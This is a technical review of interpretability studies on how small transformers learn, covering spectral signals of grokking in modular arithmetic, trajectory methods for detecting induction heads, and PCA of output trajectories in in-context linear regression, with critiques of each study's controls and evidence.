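4. Push the attention weights along one direction by 0.5% of their total length. For every pair (a, b), record the resulting change in the network's final internal activity.
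5. Square the length of that change, average it over all pairs with the same answer, and split the resulting 97 numbers into frequencies.

For example, if the changes to a network's two weights are (2, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 1), their Gram matrix has eigenvalues 8, 1 and 0. Most of the movement is along the first weight.

The changes in step 1 must be differences between saved snapshots, not single training steps. The optimiser, AdamW, moves each weight by at most about 0.001 per step in these runs, so the eigenvalues for ten single-step changes would add up to no more than about 1.3. *Spectral Edge Dynamics* (Xu, 2026) reports eigenvalue gaps of 14 to 19 for windows of ten. In *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, Xu (2026) took snapshots every 100 steps. At that spacing, 20 changes cover about 2,000 steps. The addition runs generalised after only 2,500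 to 3,100 steps, so the leading directions at that point summarise most of the training run, not just the transition.

### The falling gap

Xu tracks the gap between the second and third eigenvalues to detect grokking. The gap fell by a factor of 15 to 110 (40 on average) in all 12 runs that grokked, and fell comparably in only one of the 24 controls. The most useful controls are the six runs with weight decay on the two operations that the networks never learned. The gap fell in only one of these six, so weight decay alone does not usually cause the drop.

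Xu's papers disagree about the exception. The study of functional modes places it in one of these six runs, at step 41,700. *Spectral Edge Dynamics* instead describes a run on a² + b² without weight decay that grokked late. If that account is right, the falling gap would be a correct detection.

A smaller gap means that the second and third eigenvalues have become more alike, but Xu interprets the falling gap as the top two directions separating from the rest. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026), which finds the same fall on two other tasks, interprets it as a collapse onto a single direction. This fits the modular runs better, since 9 of the 12 ended with the edge directly after the first direction.

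The gap also depends on the size of the weight changes. Eigenvalues grow with the square of the changes, so if all changes were 6.3 times smaller, the gap would fall 40-fold without any direction changing. The ratio of eigenvalues at the edge does not depend on this scale. Early in training, it averaged 1.4 in the runs that grokked and 2.8 in matched runs without weight decay, so the networks that only memorised had more concentrated updates.

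A spectral signal can also depend on the type of neuron. Xu (2026), in *Feature Repulsion and Spectral Lock-in*, tested a detector based on the ratio of the second to the third eigenvalue in a simpler network for addition modulo 71. With squaring neurons, it fired in all 15 runs that grokked and in none of the 15 controls. Networks with ReLU neurons also grokked, but the detector never fired. Even with squaring neurons, it fired about 35 epochs after test accuracy reached 99%, and it gave false alarms in all three controls when the window was 5 or 10 changes.

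### Addition and multiplication

The published spectra all come from one seed, after grokking. Concentration is the share of power at the strongest frequency.

| Task | Waves over | Peaks of the first three directions | Concentration | Lower-ranked directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | the sum | 26, 26, 25 | 0.33, 0.16, 0.40 | 0.18 on average |
| ab | the discrete logarithm | 29, 29, 29 | up to 0.32 | lower |
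| a − b | the difference | 16, 6, 32 | about 0.16 | about 0.16 |
| a² + b² | five alternatives | no dominant peak | 0.10–0.15 | similar |

For addition, the first and third directions are far above 0.136, the level that white noise exceeds 5% of the time. The second is only slightly above it. The fourth direction, which Xu counts as below the edge, reaches 0.18 at frequency 8, and the fifth also peaks at frequency 26. The waves therefore also appear outside the leading directions.

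The position of the edge is also uncertain. *Spectral Edge Dynamics*, which uses a window of ten changes, places it after the first direction by the end of training in this addition run. By that definition, the third direction, which has the highest concentration, would not count as leading.

Xu treats frequencies 25 and 26 as a single mode, but they are different waves, and nothing in modular addition makes neighbouring frequencies similar. If we rename every number x as 2x modulo 97, the task stays the same, but the two frequencies become 36 and 13.

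Multiplication needs waves over the numbers' discrete logarithms instead of the numbers themselves. Every nonzero number modulo 97 is a power of 5, and its discrete logarithm is the exponent. Multiplying two numbers adds their exponents modulo 96. For a smaller example, modulo 7, 2 = 3² and 6 = 3³, so 2 × 6 = 3⁵ = 5. When Xu grouped the responses by the sum of the two logarithms instead of the product itself, the first direction's concentration rose from 0.054 to 0.32, and all three leading directions peaked at frequency 29.

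The starting value of 0.054 is below the average of about 0.093 that white noise would give, which indicates an unusually even spread of power across ordinary frequencies. A multiplicative wave should produce this spread. By a standard result on Gauss sums, a pure wave over the discrete logarithm puts at most 1/24 of its power, or 0.042, into any one ordinary frequency. Because the wrong basis pushes the concentration below the noise level, the sixfold improvement from 0.054 to 0.32 overstates the strength of the wave. The final value is about 3.4 times the noise level.

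The reverse check also worked. In the logarithmic basis, the concentration for addition fell to between 20% and 30% of its original value.

### Subtraction and a² + b²

The subtraction results show why white noise is not a sufficient baseline. The leading directions average about 0.16, which would pass the 5% test, but the lower-ranked directions have the same average. Xu reports this as a negative result. The grouping may be partly responsible, because averaging over all pairs with the same difference could hide patterns that treat a and b differently. *Interpreting Grokked Transformers in Complex Modular Arithmetic* reports that subtraction makes the transformer strongly asymmetric.

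For a² + b², Xu tried five bases, including waves over the answer, waves over its discrete logarithm, and waves based on a factorisation of a² + b² modulo 97. The highest concentration was about 0.15. With white noise, the highest of five would exceed 0.165 in 5% of cases, so there is no evidence of a dominant wave.

Xu then tested whether the network combines addition and multiplication, because a² + b² can be written as (a + b)² − 2ab. A regression predicted the full change in activity from waves over the sum, waves over the discrete logarithm of the product, and cross-terms, which multiply one kind of wave by the other. The table gives the share of variance the regression explained (R²).

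| Task | Both kinds of wave | With cross-terms |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 0.18–0.31 | 0.29–0.40 |
| ab | 0.12–0.27 | 0.23–0.37 |
| a² + b² | 0.03–0.04 | 0.15–0.16 |

The cross-terms add between 0.09 and 0.12 for every task. Xu describes them as a fourfold boost specific to a² + b², but the ratio is large for that task only because its starting value is so small.

Cross-terms are also too flexible to identify a composition. The sum and product of two numbers determine the pair, apart from its order. For example, if the sum is 8 and the product is 15, the numbers are 3 and 5. A complete set of cross-terms could therefore fit any response that does not change when a and b are swapped, except on pairs that contain 0. This includes the response of a network that squares each input separately and never computes a + b or ab. A convincing test would need to choose a small set of cross-terms in advance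 and compare it with the same number of unrelated features on held-out pairs.

### Heads, activity and sparse features

Xu's case that the structure is functional also relies on three negative results. For the first, which concerns attention heads, Xu divided each direction into blocks by layer, head and type of weight matrix, and found that the largest block held about 14% of the squared length. This division gives 32 blocks, so the largest holds about 4.5 times the equal share of 1/32. Xu instead compares it with 1/8, the equal share for eight heads. The direction is still far from concentrated in one head, but it may be less evenly spread than Xu suggests.

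The second concerns the change in internal activity that a push produces across all inputs. This change had an effective rank of about 40 out of 128, so no small set of activity patterns accounts for it. In the third, the sparse-autoencoder test, the leading directions shared no more features than random weight directions did.

All three tests concern the directions of weight change, not the trained circuit, so they can't show that representation-level tools would miss the mechanism.

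### How squaring changes the frequency

Step 5 of the method squares the response, which can change its frequency. Suppose a push changes the activity along one direction by cos(ws), where s is the sum and w = 2πk/p. Its square is

cos²(ws) = ½ + ½cos(2ws),

a wave of twice the frequency. With p = 7 and k = 1, the values are as follows.

| s | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
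| cos(ws) | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 0.62 |
| Squared | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.05 | 0.39 |

The first row rises and falls once, the second twice. Other responses behave differently:

- With a constant part c, the square contains 2c·cos(ws) + ½cos(2ws). The original frequency is then the stronger one if c is above ¼.
- If the response moves round a circle, with cos(ws) in one direction of activity and sin(ws) in another, the squares add up to 1 and the wave disappears.
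- Two waves of different frequencies along the same direction produce new waves at the sum and difference of their frequencies.

A peak in Xu's maps therefore need not be at a frequency the circuit uses. If doubling were responsible, the peak at 26 would come from a wave of frequency 13, and the peak at 25 would come from a wave of frequency 36. Doubling 36 gives 72, which is equivalent to frequency 25 on inputs modulo 97 because 97 − 72 = 25.

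Xu reports that, for the first direction in addition, the main principal component of the unsquared response also peaks at 26, with a concentration of 0.67, so doubling is unlikely to explain that peak. Doubling can't explain the multiplication peak at 29, because the logarithms repeat every 96 steps and doubled frequencies are therefore always even. For subtraction, the third direction's peak at 32 is twice the first direction's peak at 16, so it could be a doubled wave rather than a separate mode.

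### Whether the circuit uses the same frequencies

Xu concludes that the same frequencies appear in the training dynamics and in the trained weights. For addition modulo 97, Xu attributes frequency 25 to Nanda and colleagues. But Nanda and colleagues trained their five networks modulo 113, and none of them used frequency 25 or 26. Even if one had, it wouldn't confirm the match, because frequencies vary with the random seed.

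A researcher could run the missing test by reading the frequencies from the embeddings and output weights of each of the three addition runs, then checking whether the peaks match those frequencies across seeds. If a network uses five of the 48 frequencies, a single random peak would match one of them about 10% of the time, so one match in one run would be weak evidence.

Xu also used random weight directions as a control in the sparse-feature test but not for the Fourier concentrations. This control matters all the more because Xu's directions include only attention weights, whereas Nanda and colleagues, as *Directions That Don't Drift* (2026) notes, locate the circuit in the embeddings, the hidden neurons and the output weights.

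Weight decay may be a more specific alternative explanation. *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (Xu, 2026) separates movement along the first direction into a part from the gradient and a part from weight decay, on balanced parentheses and on SCAN, a task of translating commands into actions. The gradient supplied 98% and 89% of the movement respectively before grokking, but only 5% and 0.2% at grokking. Weight decay moves all weights straight towards zero, so a direction it dominates probably points largely along the weights. Pushing the network along such a direction mostly rescales its attention weights by 0.5%, and rescaling a network that computes with waves may well disturb its activity in waves. For modular arithmetic, Xu states that the gradient stays active along the first direction but gives no percentages.

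The same problem affects the strongest causal result in that paper. Removing the first two directions from the attention weights cut accuracy on parentheses by 26 to 62 percentage points, while removing random directions had no effect. If the first direction resembles the weights, removing it deletes much of them, whereas removing a random direction deletes almost none. A fair control would remove an equally large part of the weights.

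For modular arithmetic, Xu instead intervened on training, using 16 principal components of the trajectory. Weakening the part of every gradient outside these components by 75% delayed grokking by 600 to 800 steps, while doing the same with random subspaces had little effect at intermediate strengths. But a random subspace contains almost none of the gradient, so this control shrinks nearly the whole gradient by the same factor, which the optimiser largely cancels. When Xu completely removed the part of every gradient outside the 16 components, none of the 12 runs grokked, so movement along the main directions was not enough for learning.

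### Reuse across tasks

Xu also trained one network on addition, multiplication and a² + b², with shared layers and a separate output layer for each task. The concentration at frequency 26 was 0.20, compared with 0.09 in a network trained only on a² + b², and the peak was at frequency 26 instead of 17. Xu takes this as evidence that the a² + b² computation reuses the addition circuit.

The measurement can't support that conclusion. Xu defines the response as a change in the internal activity that all three output layers take as input. This activity has to contain the information needed for addition, so a wave over a + b could appear there even if the output layer for a² + b² didn't use it. Frequency 26 also comes from the separate addition network, and Xu doesn't show that the joint network used it for addition.

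The order of learning also makes it harder to argue that a² + b² reuses the addition circuit. Xu (2026) reports in *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* that in this run the network grokked multiplication at step 17,900, a² + b² at step 24,800 and addition at step 30,500. Nanda and colleagues' results suggest that the addition circuit may have been forming earlier, but it did not yet work on new pairs when the network grokked a² + b².

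Xu's comparison of loss gradients is somewhat better evidence of sharing, because it treats each task's loss separately. Leading directions had similar effects on the tasks' losses, scoring 0.8 to 0.9 where 1 means equal effects, while lower-ranked directions scored 0.3 to 0.5. This shows that the tasks depend on the same weights, but rescaling all attention weights could also affect every task. To test reuse, a researcher could remove the wave of frequency 26 from the shared activity and check whether accuracy on a² + b² falls. Xu also proposes training a² + b² with only one of the other two operations at a time.

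### Choosing a basis with the answer in hand

The method groups responses by the correct answer, so it can only find patterns that depend on the answer. Averaging over the 97 pairs with the same sum removes all other variation, so a concentration of 0.40 is a share of the averaged pattern, not of the direction's full effect. For addition, waves over the sum, at all frequencies together, explained between 17% and 29% of the full change in activity.

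A function of the sum can have any mixture of frequencies, so grouping by the answer does not by itself produce a dominant wave. In this respect, Xu's concentrations are stronger evidence than the overlap between a kernel's eigenvectors and a complete family of waves. But this holds only if the researcher fixes the order of the answers in advance. If we arrange 97 random numbers from a normal distribution so that they rise once and fall once, about 90% of their power is at frequency 1.

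This objection does not apply to the discrete logarithm, because the algebra of multiplication determines the logarithm up to the choice of base. Replacing base 5 with another suitable base renumbers the frequencies but does not change the concentration, and some bases would turn frequency 29 into frequency 1. The number 29 can therefore be compared only with a circuit frequency measured in the same network and with the same base.

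## Can trajectory analysis detect the learning of induction?

Trajectory analysis can show roughly when a network learns induction, and it can find directions in weight space that this learning depends on. It has not yet identified the two-head circuit. The method that comes closest works best on a finished model rather than on a trajectory.

### A turn in the per-token losses

The earliest test is in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. The researchers trained small transformers with one to six layers for 10,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 50 steps. They then compared the checkpoints by their losses:

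1. Choose 10,000 tokens, each from a different text, and record every checkpoint's loss on each of them. A checkpoint is now a list of 10,000 numbers.
2. Pool the lists from several models and apply PCA.
3. Draw each model's training run as a path in the plane of the first two components.

Because the method compares losses instead of weights, networks of different sizes can share one plot.

For every model with more than one layer, the path turned sharply while induction heads were forming. Over the same period, the gap between the loss at the 50th token and the lower loss at the 500th grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (the unit of loss). On the opening of a Harry Potter novel, the networks' predictions changed in two ways that an induction head would cause. They became better at completing "Dursley", which had appeared earlier, and worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs", because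 "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times until then.

However, the researchers chose the window from the advantage of late tokens over early ones, not from the PCA plot. The plot therefore confirms a change whose timing they already knew. They did not test whether someone with only the plot would have picked the same window.

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang et al., 2024) located the stages without using a measure of induction, by estimating the local learning coefficient at many checkpoints of a two-layer model. The coefficient measures how quickly the set of nearby low-loss weights shrinks as the loss limit is lowered. Plateaus in its curve divided training into five stages. Previous-token heads formed in the third stage and induction heads in the fourth, so a single turn in a PCA plot may combine two steps of learning.

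The timing also agrees in a small language model saved every 100 steps. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) reports that just after the induction heads began to form, the losses on repeated groups of tokens became more strongly correlated under small random changes to the weights.

### The one-layer model as a negative control

Induction needs a previous-token head in an earlier layer, so an ordinary one-layer model cannot form induction heads. The one-layer model's path in the PCA plot did not turn.

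The one-layer model was trained on the same text in the same order as the others. It also rules out the rising learning rate as the cause of the turn. In the small models, the turn happened between 1 and 3 billion tokens, and the learning rate was still rising until 1.5 billion. If that rise had caused the turn, the one-layer model should have shown it too, but it did not.

The researchers call the one-layer result "pretty weak evidence by itself", since one-layer models could differ from deeper ones in many other ways. The joint PCA is also a problem because most of the checkpoints come from deeper models, so its plane is weighted towards the changes those models share. A one-layer model that turned in some other direction could still look straight in this plane. A separate PCA of the one-layer model would show whether it turned.

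A positive control strengthens the case. The researchers changed the keys, the vectors that a head uses to decide where to look, so that each key mixes in the one before it:

k′ⱼ = s·kⱼ + (1 − s)·kⱼ₋₁,

where training sets s between 0 and 1 for each head. With this change, a single layer has access to the preceding token. The modified one-layer model went through the same abrupt improvement in in-context learning as the deeper models, and the modified two-layer model did so earlier than usual. This also weighs against the idea that the change marks the point at which layers learn to work together in general, because a one-layer model has no other layer to work with.

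The researchers also removed attention heads one at a time and compared the resulting loss changes with the overall change across the window. In the small attention-only models, the heads whose removal had an effect similar to undoing the change were mainly induction heads. In the six-layer model, removing one head that was not an induction head also had this effect, so the direction of the turn does not perfectly identify induction.

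### Ranking directions by their effect on outputs

Honarvar starts from weights instead of losses. The singular value decomposition writes the weight change between checkpoints t and t + 1 as

vₜ = Σₖ aₖₜ uₖ,

where uₖ is the k-th mode and aₖₜ is the distance moved along it in that interval. The effect of a unit step along uₖ on the outputs is

φₖₜ = Jₜuₖ,

where Jₜ is the Jacobian at checkpoint t. This quantity is called a Jacobian-vector product, and computing it doesn't require the full Jacobian. For the small transformers, Honarvar moved the weights by 0.001 along uₖ, ran the network again and divided the change in outputs by 0.001. Multiplying φₖₜ by aₖₜ gives the mode's contribution to the output change in that interval.

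Honarvar adds up each mode's contributions over a few chosen intervals and ranks the modes by the squared size of the total. This ranking can differ a lot from a ranking by amount of motion. Suppose the weights move 10 units in a direction that changes an output by 0.01 per unit, and 1 unit in a direction that changes it by 0.5 per unit. The larger movement changes the output by 0.1, and the smaller one changes it by 0.5.

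### Copying, induction and memorisation

Honarvar applied the method to small transformers that predict one token at the end of a short sequence. In the copying task, the answer is the last content token in the sequence. In the induction task, the last token (the anchor) has occurred before, and the answer is the token that followed it. In the memorisation task, each sequence has a fixed random answer.

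The experiment consisted of 675 runs, which covered these tasks with one, two or three layers, 15 combinations of sequence length and vocabulary, and five seeds. Every network reached 100% accuracy on its training sequences. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the participation ratio at step 50,000, halfway through training.

| Runs | Copying | Induction | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
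| All | 3.8 ± 0.4 | 11.0 ± 3.9 | 13.0 ± 3.2 |
| Lengths 4 and 6 only | 3.7 ± 0.4 | 8.3 ± 2.9 | 12.0 ± 3.4 |
| Vocabularies of 12 and 16 only | 3.8 ± 0.5 | 12.5 ± 3.5 | 14.7 ± 2.2 |

The ratio clearly distinguishes copying but barely separates induction from memorisation. If the values are roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen induction run has a lower ratio than a randomly chosen memorisation run only about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For lengths 4 and 6, the figure is about 80%.

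One possible reason is that the induction networks memorised too. Each network trained on only 30 to 240 sequences, few enough to memorise, and the runs had no test sequences to check for this. The experiment therefore can't show what the ratio would be for a network known to have learned the rule.

The ratio also depends heavily on how Honarvar combines the intervals. The table uses a single interval of 100 steps. In one-layer induction networks with length 6 and six content tokens, Honarvar instead summed each mode's contributions over five intervals before computing the ratio, which was about 2.0.

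Honarvar also tested how many modes it takes to reproduce the trained network's top prediction on every training sequence. Induction needed one mode, copying two, and random labels about ten. The induction task may have been easy, though, because its sequences had only four tokens. If these follow the rule Honarvar gives for length 6, each one consists of a task token, the anchor, the answer and the anchor again. The answer is then always the third token, so a head that always attends to the previous position can solve the task without comparing any tokens.

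*Phase Space Attention* (2026) warns of the same problem in tests of attention heads. A head that attends a fixed distance back can score highly on a standard induction measure without using the previous-token step. Honarvar's one-mode result therefore shows that a single direction can carry a simple copying rule, but not that it can carry induction.

### Blocking the leading modes during training

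The suppression experiment is a better test because it uses longer sequences and holds some of them out. After the task token come five content tokens from a vocabulary of six, such as F K T G K, where the answer is T. There are 30 pairs of anchor and answer, three positions for the pair and 12 ordered choices of the two filler tokens, which makes 1,080 sequences. Honarvar used 864 for training and 216 for testing, with five seeds:

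1. Train a one-layer network with 13,472 weights for 10,000 steps and record the weights every ten steps. Extract the modes from the 1,000 weight changes and rank them by their effect on outputs for the training sequences.
2. Return to the same starting weights and train again on the same sequences. At every step, replace the gradient g by g − Σₖ (g · uₖ)uₖ, which removes its part along the top one, three or five modes.
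3. Repeat step 2 with the two controls: modes outside the top five with a similar amount of motion, and shuffled copies of the leading modes.

The table gives the average accuracy on the held-out sequences.

| Blocked directions | Number blocked | Step 7,000 | Step 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 95.7% | 99.4% |
| Leading modes | 1 | 29.8% | 34.6% |
| Leading modes | 3 | 21.5% | 35.6% |
| Leading modes | 5 | 38.6% | 48.3% |
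| Similar motion | 1, 3, 5 | 89.1%, 86.1%, 87.0% | 93.2%, 93.7%, 98.0% |
| Shuffled | 1, 3, 5 | 95.7%, 96.0%, 95.8% | 99.5%, 99.5%, 99.5% |

At step 7,000, blocking the leading modes gave lower accuracy than either control in all five seeds, whether Honarvar blocked one, three or five modes. If the three kinds of direction were equivalent, the probability of this result would be 1 in 243 for any given number of modes.

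The blocked networks did little better than guessing. Picking at random among the three tokens in the sequence that differ from the anchor gives 33% accuracy. The first content token is never the answer, so a network that also excludes it would get 44% without identifying which token follows the anchor.

The shuffled control is easy to pass because shuffled directions, like Xu's random subspaces, usually contain almost none of the gradient. The similar-motion control is more demanding because it blocks directions along which the weights moved. Its results varied widely between seeds, with standard deviations of 18 to 20 percentage points at step 7,000, and two of its 15 runs did not reach 90% by the end. The match may also be loose, since a leading mode with far more motion than any mode outside the top five has no good match.

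The experiment shows that these networks depended on the leading modes within 10,000 steps. They might have learned without them given more training, since accuracy was still rising in some conditions when training stopped. Blocking five modes also did less harm than blocking one or three, which is hard to explain if each mode carries its own part of the skill.

The modes come from a finished reference run with the same starting weights, so the method can't yet identify in advance which directions a new run will need. The held-out test also can't show that the network learned a general rule, because every pair of anchor and answer appears in the training sequences. A network with 30 separate detectors, one for each pair, could pass it.

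More fundamentally, the network has only one layer, so it can't contain the standard induction circuit. Its feedforward layer and learned position information may be enough for another solution on such short sequences. In *Phase Space Attention*, where the distance between repeats varied, a linear readout after a single layer of ordinary attention predicted the next token with 0.86% accuracy, barely above the 0.78% expected by chance. The blocked modes therefore matter for an induction *task*, but the mechanism behind them is unknown, and Honarvar does not connect them to particular heads.

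### Are the modes stable?

Honarvar tested whether the modes depend on the spacing of checkpoints within a run, but has not tested whether the same modes recur in different runs. The test used one-layer induction networks with 30 training sequences and measured the overlap between the top five modes at wider spacings and those at a spacing of 100 steps. A perfect overlap is 1.

| Spacing in steps | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
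|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the 100-step modes | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.53 |

In similar runs, the weight changes together spanned about 50 dimensions, so two random sets of five directions within that space would have an overlap of 5/50 = 0.10. The leading modes overlap much more than this, so they are clearly not arbitrary. But saving only every tenth checkpoint replaces nearly half of the subspace, which makes it hard to treat an individual mode as a unit of learning. The number of modes needed for 90% of the output effect was more stable, falling only from 3.0 to 2.0 on average.

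### Finding the heads

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, began with attention heads instead of directions in the whole weight space. They studied the two-layer model that Hoogland and colleagues had analysed, in which earlier work had identified five heads of the induction circuit. For one head at a time, they let the weights wander randomly near their trained values and kept all other weights fixed. The head's susceptibility for a token is

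χ = −Cov(L, ℓ − L),

where ℓ is the loss on that token and L is the average loss. After standardisation, a negative value means that changes which damage the head's overall performance also tend to make this token harder to predict. This suggests that the head normally helps to predict it.

Baker and colleagues collected these values for many tokens and applied PCA separately to the eight heads of each layer. In both layers, the second component loaded positively on exactly the heads in the induction circuit and negatively on the others. If the signs were random but not all equal, this match would occur about once in 127 times per layer. Among tokens, the component contrasted repeated sequences with word endings. The induction circuit also appeared in the second component for three other seeds.

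This is the clearest recovery of the induction circuit by an extraction method, but someone who didn't already know the mechanism could easily have missed it. The second component explained only 1.83% of the variance in the first layer and 0.39% in the second. A researcher who kept just enough components to explain 95% of the variance would have discarded it in both layers.

A version that used the whole training trajectory gave less clear results. Baker and colleagues recorded each head's average susceptibility on several datasets at every checkpoint and applied PCA to all 16 heads together. The second component loaded strongly on one previous-token head. The third loaded strongly on both induction heads, but with the opposite sign to another head in the circuit. The trajectory version therefore separated the induction heads from most other heads in their layer but split the circuit across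 components.

### Changing what the network learns

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) used the second component to alter training. They selected the tokens with large negative values, which mostly belong to repeated sequences, and multiplied their loss by 0, 1, 2 or 4. They trained four models at each setting and measured the attention patterns of the resulting heads.

With a weight of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With weights of 2 and 4, they formed earlier and matched repeated sequences more strongly. Models with the normal weight usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weight of 4 often had three. Unlike Honarvar's suppression experiment, this one shows an effect on heads with a known role.

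The result confirms that the component selects tokens relevant to induction, but it's weaker evidence that the method is necessary. Removing the loss on repeated sequences should discourage induction heads however a researcher selects the sequences. Useful controls would be selecting repeated sequences with a simple text search and reweighting an equal number of random tokens.

These runs also provide a better negative control than the one-layer model. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) tracked susceptibilities through training and found that the second component's share of the variance rose notably as the induction circuit formed. Wang and Murfet found no similar rise in the models with a weight of 0. Those models have the same number of layers and heads as the normal ones, so a difference in architecture can't explain why the rise is missing.

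Honarvar's method still needs a test on a network where the relevant directions are known. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* describes a suitable one, a simplified two-layer model. Nineteen numbers describe its training, and three of them together implement an induction head. When only these three could change, the induction head still emerged, and did so slightly faster. One could score a singular value decomposition of the model's weight changes by its overlap with these three directions. Three random directions in the 19-dimensional space would have an expected overlap of 3 × 3/19 = 0.47 out of 3.

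## What do principal components of output trajectories recover in in-context linear regression?

Principal components of output trajectories recover the difference between the two known ways of solving in-context linear regression. They also show that some networks approach one solution and later switch to the other. They do not show how the networks compute either solution.

In-context linear regression is a better test of trajectory PCA than induction is, because researchers can calculate the ideal outputs exactly and plot them alongside the networks' outputs. These ideal outputs come from ridge regression, which ignores the fixed list of tasks (sets of hidden coefficients) used in training, and dMMSE, which relies on it.

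### One PCA for 24 training runs

Carroll and colleagues used a two-layer transformer with four attention heads per layer and 2.65 million weights. Each sequence contained 16 (x, y) pairs, and each x consisted of eight numbers. They trained 23 networks on lists of 1 to 32,768 tasks, and one network on a new task in every sequence. All 24 started from the same weights and trained for 150,000 steps.

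Each longer list contains all the tasks from the shorter ones, so one task, the root task, is on every list. This makes it possible to compare the networks on the same familiar inputs. The method, joint trajectory PCA, has five steps:

1. Generate 512 sequences from the root task.
2. At each of 2,203 checkpoints, record the network's 16 predictions for every sequence. A checkpoint is now a list of 8,192 numbers.
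3. Stack the lists from all 24 runs into one table with 52,872 rows, and fit a single PCA to it.
4. Draw each run as a curve in the plane of the first two components.
5. Calculate the predictions of ridge regression and dMMSE for the same sequences, and mark them in the plane. They play no part in the fit.

As in the PCA of losses for induction, fitting PCA to all runs jointly gives them common axes, but the components then reflect differences between runs as well as changes within each run.

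The first two components explain 27.5% of the variance, so distances in the full space are typically about 1.9 times as large as they look in the plane they span. Two curves that meet in the plane may still be far apart. It helps that Carroll and colleagues also measured each network's distance from both predictors without PCA.

### What the components capture

Ridge regression is a single point in the plane. dMMSE has a different point for each list, and these points approach the ridge point as the lists get longer.

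- The first component follows each network's loss on the root task, so it mainly records how far training has progressed.
- The second component separates ridge regression from dMMSE. It depends most on the predictions for the third, fourth and fifth pairs.
- The third component depends most on the first two pairs, and the fourth on later pairs. Carroll and colleagues do not link either to a known predictor.

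A rough calculation explains why the third to fifth pairs matter most for the second component. Suppose the list has 64 tasks. For a typical x, a wrong task's prediction differs from the right one by about 4, while the noise has a standard deviation of 0.35. About 14% of wrong tasks therefore come within two standard deviations of the right prediction on any one pair. After three pairs, an average of only 0.17 of the 63 wrong tasks have come that close on every pair, so dMMSE has usually identified the task. Ridge regression has to estimate eight coefficients, and three pairs determine only three of the eight dimensions. The predictors therefore differ a lot on the fourth pair. They become similar again once ridge regression has more than eight pairs to fit.

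This agreement is good evidence that the second component reflects the difference between the predictors, since a random direction would depend equally on all 16 positions. But evidence that networks switch between predictors has to come from the shape of the curves. Networks with short lists end near dMMSE and networks with long lists end near ridge regression, so a joint PCA would probably find a component that distinguishes them even if every network moved directly to its endpoint.

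### Approaching ridge regression and leaving it

The curves show that networks with lists of intermediate length first move towards ridge regression and then turn towards dMMSE. Carroll and colleagues call this "transient ridge". The table also gives the step at which each network's loss on new tasks was lowest.

| Tasks on the list | Path | Lowest loss on new tasks | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
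| 1–4 | Straight to dMMSE | By step 40 | dMMSE |
| 6, 8 | Slight detour | Steps 1,360–1,860 | dMMSE |
| 16–128 | Towards ridge, then away | Steps 2,570–14,700 | dMMSE |
| 182, 256 | Towards ridge, then partly away | Steps 24,900–29,700 | In between |
| 362 or more | To ridge | Step 28,300 or later | Ridge |

The most important check is the loss on new tasks, which should be high for a network that relies on its list. For lists of 16 to 128 tasks, this loss fell towards the level of ridge regression and then rose to that of dMMSE. Its minimum coincided with the turning point in the second component. The loss and the PCA used different sequences, so the two measurements support each other. Carroll and colleagues consider the turn meaningful only because of this agreement, since PCA can produce turns in time series that contain no stages.

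The result also holds for three smaller architectures, including one with a single attention head per layer. Using 16 sequences instead of 512 gives similar curves. But Carroll and colleagues combined evenly spaced checkpoints with others concentrated early in training, and the curves looked noticeably different when they kept only the evenly spaced ones. All the runs of the main architecture used the same random seed.

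Before Carroll and colleagues applied PCA, Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal had already observed the loss on new tasks fall and then rise. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports the same pattern at moderate task diversity across several settings. The transformer approaches the general solution early in training, then begins to memorise and does worse on new tasks.

The number of training tasks at which memorisation gives way to generalisation is less consistent across studies. In *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (2024), a simplified transformer made this transition when there were about as many training tasks as entries in x. Carroll and colleagues' networks still ended near dMMSE with 16 times as many tasks as entries. The threshold therefore seems to depend on the network and its training, not just on the regression problem.

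### The trade-off between loss and complexity

Carroll and colleagues explain the detour as a trade-off between loss and complexity that shifts during training. In Bayesian statistics, each solution has an approximate score of nL + λ log n, where n is the number of samples, L is the loss and λ is the local learning coefficient, used here to measure complexity. The solution with the lower score is more probable. As n grows, loss matters more relative to complexity. For example, suppose dMMSE has a loss 0.01 lower than ridge regression but a coefficient 20 higher. Ridge regression has the lower score until n reaches about 20,000. If a longer list shrinks the difference in loss to 0.001, the switch comes at about 250,000.

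The measured coefficients partly support this account. Among networks that ended near dMMSE, the coefficient rose with the number of tasks and passed the value for ridge regression at about the number where the detours begin. But it stopped rising above 32 tasks, which may mean that these networks only partly reproduced dMMSE. The formula also implies that every network trained on a finite list of tasks should eventually leave ridge regression, but those with 362 or more tasks stayed. Carroll and colleagues suggest three possible reasons, without settling on one: limited capacity, too little training, or a loss of flexibility late in training. More fundamentally, the formula describes Bayesian inference, and it isn't clear how well it applies to gradient descent.

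### Stages in a single run

An earlier analysis looked for stages in a single run. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, trained a transformer with 51,717 weights for 500,000 steps. Each sequence had eight pairs, with four numbers in each x, and a new task. There was no fixed list, so ridge regression was the ideal solution throughout. (The same work includes the two-layer language model whose stages the previous section described.)

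The first three components explained 65%, 8% and 5% of the variance. These figures are not comparable with Carroll and colleagues' 27.5%, because Hoogland and colleagues recorded all 80 numbers the network outputs per sequence, and only eight of these are predictions that count towards the loss. The components may therefore partly describe drift in outputs that training does not directly control. Carroll and colleagues avoided this problem by recording only the predictions.

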